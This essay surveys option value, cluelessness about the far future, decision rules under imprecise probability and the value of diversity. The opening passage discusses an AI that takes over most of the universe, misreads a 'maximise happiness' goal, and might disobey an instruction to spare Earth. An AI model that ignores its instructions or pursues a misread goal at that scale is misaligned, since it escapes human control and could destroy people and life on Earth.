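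If humans kept the Solar System and the AI took the rest, neither would give up much. The AI would forgo one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, and humans have so far sent only five probes on paths out of the Solar System. In 2014 Bostrom made a more generous proposal, to keep the whole Milky Way for humans and turn almost everything else into matter arranged to produce pleasure. If 4 billion galaxies are within reach, one galaxy is a quarter of a billionth of the total, which is smaller than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

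Baum and Owe also see their proposal as a hedge. Under it, an AI told to maximise happiness might misunderstand and fill the universe with worthless smiley faces, but Earth would still have its people and wildlife. This is an insurance argument, so it depends on the planner's attitude to risk. Suppose Earth is worth 1 as it is, and an attempt to transform it has an even chance of leaving it worth 1,000 or nothing. The attempt is then worth 500 on average, and a planner who cares only about averages would make it, whatever happens elsewhere.

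A risk-averse planner would choose differently. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth 10¹⁸ if the transformation succeeds and nothing if it fails, and satisfaction grows with the square root of total value, as it did for the farmer with two crops. On average, preserving Earth then adds about two million times as much satisfaction as it takes away. The planner still risks most of the universe on the transformation, so it gives up very little to avoid ending with nothing.

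People who think value should always be maximized may still object to any compromise, and Baum and Owe admit they cannot definitively refute this view. Others would leave the whole universe in its natural state. Baum and Owe reply that Earth, with all its life, is much more valuable than any other known planet, so turning lifeless planets into something better would probably be worth the loss of their natural state. They would exempt inhabited planets and other special places. They also suggest dividing the transformed region into parts, so that each could follow a different view of what is valuable.

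Preserving Earth works as a hedge only if the AI follows the instruction to leave it alone. An AI that misunderstood its instructions for the rest of the universe might also misunderstand this one, and Baum and Owe acknowledge that such a failure could destroy Earth too. The hedge therefore protects against choosing the wrong goal for everything else, but much less against an AI that does not follow instructions.

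## When nobody knows what the future is worth

In the calculations about refuges and pauses, the value of humanity's future often outweighed everything else. Nobody can look this value up, whereas a wheat breeder can estimate what a pest costs farmers and an astronomer can count asteroids. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could defend a figure for it, or even say whether it is positive.

Suppose keeping an option open costs 1, and having it is worth 1,000 if it turns out to matter. If the chance that it will matter is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, the expected benefit is between 0.001 and 10. The planner can't tell whether that exceeds the cost unless somebody can narrow down the chance. If the 1,000 could also be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the expected benefit ranges from 0.0001 to 100.

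### Good deeds with unknown results

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that ignorance of this kind affects almost everything we do, because an act's consequences continue for as long as history does. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a priest's story about his predecessor at Passau cathedral, Johann Kühberger, who said he had once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Smaller acts can matter as much, because someone who stops to help an old woman across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive.

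In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves rejects the reassuring replies that the effects fade over time and that the good and bad ones cancel out. The effects don't fade, because the number of people who owe their existence to a small delay grows with each generation. They are also unlikely to cancel out, because random effects rarely add up to zero. After a million independent steps of +1 or −1, the total is about 800 away from zero on average.

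Greaves still thinks this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. Helping the old woman might lead to a dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, and each such story about one choice has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. If we give both stories the same probability, the unforeseeable effects cancel in the expected value, even though the actual effects will not.

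Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have reasons to think one act's long-run effects would be better than another's, different reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Preventing children's deaths may raise or lower the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Because the arguments on each side are different in kind, nothing justifies giving them equal odds. The dispute about whether humanity's survival is good has the same structure. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

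### The trouble with equal odds

If we give equal odds to possibilities we know nothing about, those odds depend on how we divide the possibilities up. Greaves imagines someone drawing a book from a shelf. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours including red.

The same thing happens in the example with the stake of 1,000. If every probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 is equally likely, the average is about 0.005 and the expected benefit is 5. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, the average is about 0.0011 and the expected benefit is 1.09. Both assumptions spread the odds evenly, but an option that costs 1 is well worth buying under the first and barely worth buying under the second.

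Lenman rejects reasoning from equal odds. Greaves replies that medical statistics depend on it, since researchers often start by treating the possible results of a trial as equally likely. That is a good defence of using equal odds where patients' results will soon correct a poor starting point, but nobody will get such results about the year one million.

*Axiological Cluelessness* cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic predictions were little better than chance after about five years, and infers that we may know nothing about the world in a million years. If so, the paper argues, good and bad futures are equally likely and the expected value of the future is zero. The only expected benefit of the refuge that saved future lives at $100 each would then be saving its own inhabitants, at $20 trillion each.

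Complete ignorance about the future is weak grounds for setting its expected value at exactly zero. Suppose the future will contain either 10¹⁴ good lives or 10¹⁴ equally bad ones. If the chance of the good future is 50.0001 percent instead of 50, the expected value is 200 million good lives instead of zero. Someone who knows nothing about the distant future cannot tell those two probabilities apart.

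### Holding a range of probabilities

Greaves and Mogensen explore a different response, imprecise probability, in which the planner keeps every probability the evidence allows instead of picking one. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, under which a planner should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. Otherwise, both are permissible. In the opening example, the planner may keep the option or let it go.

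Mogensen uses this rule to compare two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation was saving a young child's life for about $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Saving a life is better if nothing else changes. But malaria nets may also affect population, economic growth and the risk of extinction, and a tiny change in extinction risk could outweigh the lives saved. If the evidence allows even one probability on which the nets do worse overall, someone who cares only about the total good may support either charity. Mogensen expects projects aimed at the distant future to do no better, since there is hardly any evidence that they work.

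Mogensen admits that nobody can prove the range must be so wide, and is inclined to accept the usual rankings of charities. But Mogensen argues that we lack a good theory of choice that supports those rankings without playing down our ignorance. Greaves adds that choosing a career or having children involves the same kind of ignorance, and that it paralyses few people.

Another option is to keep a single best guess and accept that further thought could easily change it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks this describes our position better. Greaves calls using a single probability the sceptical response, and Mogensen calls relying on one here naive. The difference affects option value. A planner whose best guess could easily change has a lot to gain from research, because research may change the decision. For a planner with a wide range of probabilities, the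 value of research is also a range rather than a single figure.

The maximality rule also has a flaw that matters for anyone buying several kinds of insurance. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on an event whose probability is very imprecise. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the second does the reverse. Someone who takes both is certain to gain $5, but the rule allows a person to refuse each bet in turn. Similarly, a planner who considers conservation projects one at a time could reject them all, even if together they were sure to produce a net benefit.

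### Consequences nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities still requires a list of what might happen. When the United States made Yellowstone a national park in 1872, nobody could have listed the use of its bacteria in copying DNA, because nobody knew what DNA did. Around 1930, people who welcomed CFCs as safe refrigerants could not have listed damage to the ozone layer. Philosophers call this unawareness. In their 2021 book *Beyond Uncertainty*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson study how a rational person should plan when they expect to think of new possibilities later, and Joe Roussos has raised the problem for very long-run planning.

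A planner can add "something else" to the list of consequences, but must then give it a value. Suppose the listed consequences are worth 2 on average, and there is a 1 percent chance of something not on the list, worth anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. The overall expected value is then between about −8 and 12. Setting the value of "something else" at zero brings back the assumption of equal odds. Here the planner can't justify that assumption with mirror-image stories, because nobody has thought of what the unlisted consequences might be.

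DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that expected values have to allow for this gap in our awareness, and that once they do, we cannot compare the overall effects of different strategies. The series it belongs to, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, concludes that someone who cares equally about everyone, for all time, has no good reason to prefer one act to another. This conclusion depends on the words "for all time", because a doctor who cares about one patient this week can list most of what matters.

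### When the unknown stake cancels

A planner may not need to know what an option is worth to choose between two ways of protecting it. Suppose two seed stores each cost 1. Store A would raise the chance that a collection survives by 0.5, and store B by 0.2. The collection is worth 1,000 if it turns out to matter, and the chance that it will is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. Store A is then worth between 0.0005 and 5, and store B between 0.0002 and 2, but A is the better of the two at any probability in that range.

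Although these ranges overlap, A is two and a half times as good as B at every probability in the range, so even the maximality rule requires the planner to prefer A. Tripling the 1,000 or dividing it by a million would not change that preference.

The unknown stake affects the choice when the alternative is not another store, or when the stores have different prices. If a clinic could do 2 units of good with the same money, store A is better only if the chance that the collection matters is above 1 in 250, and nobody knows whether it is. If A costs 2 and B costs 1, A is worth the extra money only if that chance is above 1 in 300.

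Even between two ways of protecting the same thing, the stake cancels only under certain conditions:

- The stake has to be positive. If humanity's future is bad on balance, the more effective refuge does more harm.
- Both methods have to lead to the same future. A world government and a vaccine programme might reduce the risk of extinction equally and leave very different societies behind.
- Neither method can have large side effects of its own, such as the chance that somebody will use asteroid-deflection technology as a weapon.

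The test therefore works well for seed stores but less well for protecting humanity. It helps an agency spend a budget already set aside for preservation, but it cannot determine how large that budget should be.

### Whether keeping options open escapes the problem

Defenders of option value hope to avoid these difficulties by leaving the decision to people who will know more. Quasi-option value can't be negative, so deferring the decision seems safe.

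DiGiovanni disagrees, and extends the argument to strategies that others consider robust, including doing research, preventing lock-in and saving resources for later. Keeping an option open has its own long-run effects, many of which nobody has thought of. Suppose a later choice would bring a gain of 2, while the other effects of keeping the option are worth anywhere from −5 to 5. The total then ranges from −3 to 7, so it could be negative even though the gain from the later choice cannot be.

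*Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's 2026 summary of the argument, holds that to be justified in preferring one act to another, we would have to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that this condition allows us to form that expectation indirectly. We often do so in ordinary life, as when a patient trusts a doctor's judgement without being able to repeat the reasoning.

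Keeping an option open for later generations is like trusting a doctor only if those generations will know much more than we do and want what we would want. This is hard to judge, partly because we can't foresee what they will learn. *Axiological Cluelessness* cites Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say what people will discover would already have discovered it.

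Option value arguments are least vulnerable to cluelessness when the choice is small and the same person or institution will make the later choice. If a gene bank keeps a wheat sample for another ten years, until it can afford to test it, the decision has few side effects and the bank's aims will probably have changed little. Humanity's survival, by contrast, has enormous side effects, and the later choices will fall to other people, who may not share our aims.

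### Rules for choosing without probabilities

Planners who lack reliable probabilities can use other decision rules. The table applies several to the opening example. The last column adds the possibility that keeping the option does harm, which would make the stake −1,000. In that column, the two averages give the good and bad stakes equal odds.

| Rule | Stake of 1,000 | Stake of 1,000 or −1,000 |
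|---|---|---|
| Best average, every probability equally likely | Keep | Drop |
| Best average, every order of magnitude equally likely | Keep, just | Drop |
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| Best worst case | Drop | Drop |
| Smallest possible regret | Keep | Drop |
| Refuse anything with an expected loss that could exceed 2 | Either | Drop |

The worst-case rule judges each act by its lowest expected value in the range. That value is −0.999 for keeping the option and zero for dropping it, so the rule favors dropping it. Mogensen objects that such pessimism may be reasonable but surely isn't required. The regret rule favors the act with the smallest possible shortfall from the best alternative. Dropping the option could forgo an expected gain of 9, while keeping it could lose at most 0.999, so this rule favors keeping it. If the stake might be negative, keeping the option could lose 11, and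 the regret rule favors dropping it.

The last rule is an example of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. The planner has to supply the threshold. If it were 0.5 instead of 2, keeping the option would fail the rule in both columns.

Robust decision-making, a method developed at RAND, combines this idea with computer models. Analysts test a plan against thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions that make it fail, and then change it so that it fails less often. A water company might test a reservoir against many combinations of rainfall and population growth without having to say how likely each combination is. A slightly larger reservoir that copes with most of them may be a better choice than the one that would be cheapest if the official forecast proved correct.

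The method still assumes that the models include the futures that matter and that people can recognise failure. Both assumptions are reasonable for a water company, because everyone agrees that dry taps are bad. Analysts planning for a million years would have to score futures full of digital minds or genetically altered people, and they may disagree about which of those are failures, which more computer runs would not resolve.

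### Endless copies of the best life

Even a perfect forecast would not settle the value of diversity, because that value depends on ethics. According to the total view in population ethics, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of wellbeing. Variety is then useful only as a means to wellbeing. A planner might keep many ways of life while trying to find out which is best, but the best use of any resources left after that would be to replicate the best one.

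Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, describes a "monoculture problem" by comparing a world of very different, excellent lives with an equally large world of identical copies of the best-off person in the first. On most theories, the world of copies is better. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would surely be an improvement. The improved world would have the same number of people at the same level of wellbeing as the world of copies, so if only those levels matter, the two are equally good. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied world. A civilization of digital minds could copy themselves, though people can't today.

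On the Saturation View, near-duplicate experiences add less and less value. The draft compares types of experience to points on a colour wheel, with a lamp above each point. A good experience sends current to the lamp for its type and to nearby lamps, and each extra unit of current adds less brightness. The value of a world is the brightness from its good experiences minus the brightness from its bad ones.

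In a simplified version with no spillover between types, x units of welfare of one type are worth

f(x) = x/(1 + x/10).

A world with 100 units of one type scores 9.1, while one with 100 units spread evenly over ten types scores 50. No single type can score more than 10. The next table covers the case where variety reduces the total, so that a planner can have either 100 units of one type or only 50 units spread over ten.

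| Way of counting | 100 units, one type | 50 units, ten types | Gain from choosing variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| f(x) as above | 9.1 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| f(x) with 10,000 in place of 10 | 99.0 | 50.0 | −49.0 |

The first two rows differ in the sign of variety's value. The last row shows that accepting the Saturation View does not settle the sign either, because it depends on how quickly copies lose value. MacAskill prefers a version in which copies lose value only once there are an enormous number of them. A world like today's would then be worth almost exactly what the total view implies, so the theory gives little extra reason to preserve variety now. MacAskill's version also counts only experiences, so a rare orchid would matter only through its effects on beings that can feel.

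The theory also caps the value at stake. With ten types, the simplified world can never be worth more than 100, so a guaranteed gain of 1 is better than any gamble with less than a 1 in 100 chance of success, however many lives are involved. This could keep tiny probabilities of vast futures from outweighing everything else. But the cap in MacAskill's preferred version is so high that the long-run future could still dominate many calculations.

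### Objections to the Saturation View

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that replacing the world of copies with the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In his follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill replies that the varied world is better because of the pattern of value in it, not because each person benefits. He also compares the world to a single life. Few people would choose to repeat their best moment forever, even if they could never get bored. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person who chooses a varied life experiences all of it, but nobody experiences all the variety of a world.

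Several other objections follow from the idea that an experience's value depends on what else exists:

- **Distant lives affect local decisions.** Whether to create a new society could depend on how the ancient Egyptians or unknown aliens lived. MacAskill replies that each experience affects only a tiny part of the range of types, so this will seldom matter.
- **An infinite universe may already contain everything.** A reader pointed out that every type might then be saturated, and nothing we did would add value. The draft suggests counting infinitely small improvements, which could still break ties.
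- **Unusual people may get priority.** If the theory counts whole lives, it can favour helping someone with a rare way of life over someone worse off whose life is common. This is one reason why MacAskill would rather count experiences.

MacAskill considers the treatment of suffering the strongest argument against the view. If suffering saturates too, adding more of a common kind hardly counts. Under f(x), 1,000 units of one type of suffering count as −9.90, and 2,000 units as −9.95. A single new kind of good experience worth 0.1 would add 0.099, so doubling the suffering and creating that one experience would count as an improvement. Adding up suffering without a limit avoids this, but then even a tiny risk of the worst future could again outweigh the capped utopia.

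Variety may also appeal to us partly for reasons unrelated to final value. The draft acknowledges that variety is useful for learning and as a hedge. MacAskill thinks that varied lives would be better even without these benefits. Anyone who agrees has to be careful not to count the same intuition both as a reason for insurance and as evidence of final value.

### Diversity for its own sake

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Eric Schwitzgebel asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. Most people would hope that it had life, and something like reefs, rainforests, bats and squid rather than only microbes. Schwitzgebel thinks they would also hope for inhabitants with different tastes and moral opinions. Since the planet could never be useful to us, these hopes suggest that we value diversity for its own sake.

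Schwitzgebel says this vividly states the view but doesn't argue for it. The rainforest and the microbes also differ in more than their diversity, since squid and bats have minds and microbes presumably do not. A reader also objected that if one answer to a moral dilemma is correct, it is odd to hope that some people will act on the wrong one.

*On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) describes a more careful test. The universe is about to end, and humanity can save three objects in an indestructible capsule that nobody will ever open. It can choose from three unknown kinds of object, called blarghs, criftulas and dombits. Baum and Owe would save one of each instead of three of the same, and conclude that diversity has at least some value in itself. The test rules out usefulness, beauty and differences in quality as reasons for the choice. It still relies on the reader's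 intuition, and some readers may feel that it makes no difference what is in the capsule.

They are less sure about bad things. They tentatively think that if the capsule had to carry three people in agony, it would be better for all three to have the same kind of pain. This resembles Maier's point that preserving every species preserves the parasites too, except that here the variety itself is part of the harm.

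Laws and treaties already treat diversity as valuable in itself. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, begins by recognising "the intrinsic value of biological diversity". But as Baum and Owe report, the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out in 1986 that this value can't fully explain why people mind so much about extinctions, because losing one species among millions barely reduces diversity. Neil Levy made the same point about cultures, using an imaginary machine that painlessly turns willing members of a minority into members of the majority. Many people feel that something is lost when the machine is used, but with thousands of cultures in the world, very little of that loss is diversity. People may instead value the particular species or culture.

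Baum and Owe also ask how much else of value they would give up for diversity if a genie could rearrange the universe. One of them would use diversity only to choose between options that were otherwise equally good. The other would give up only a little wellbeing for it. Under f(x), 10 units of welfare spread over ten types are worth as much as 100 units of one type, so a planner could give up as much as 90 percent of all wellbeing for variety. A government that used diversity only as a tiebreaker would save the more distinctive of two equally useful species, but it would not close a hospital ward to do so.
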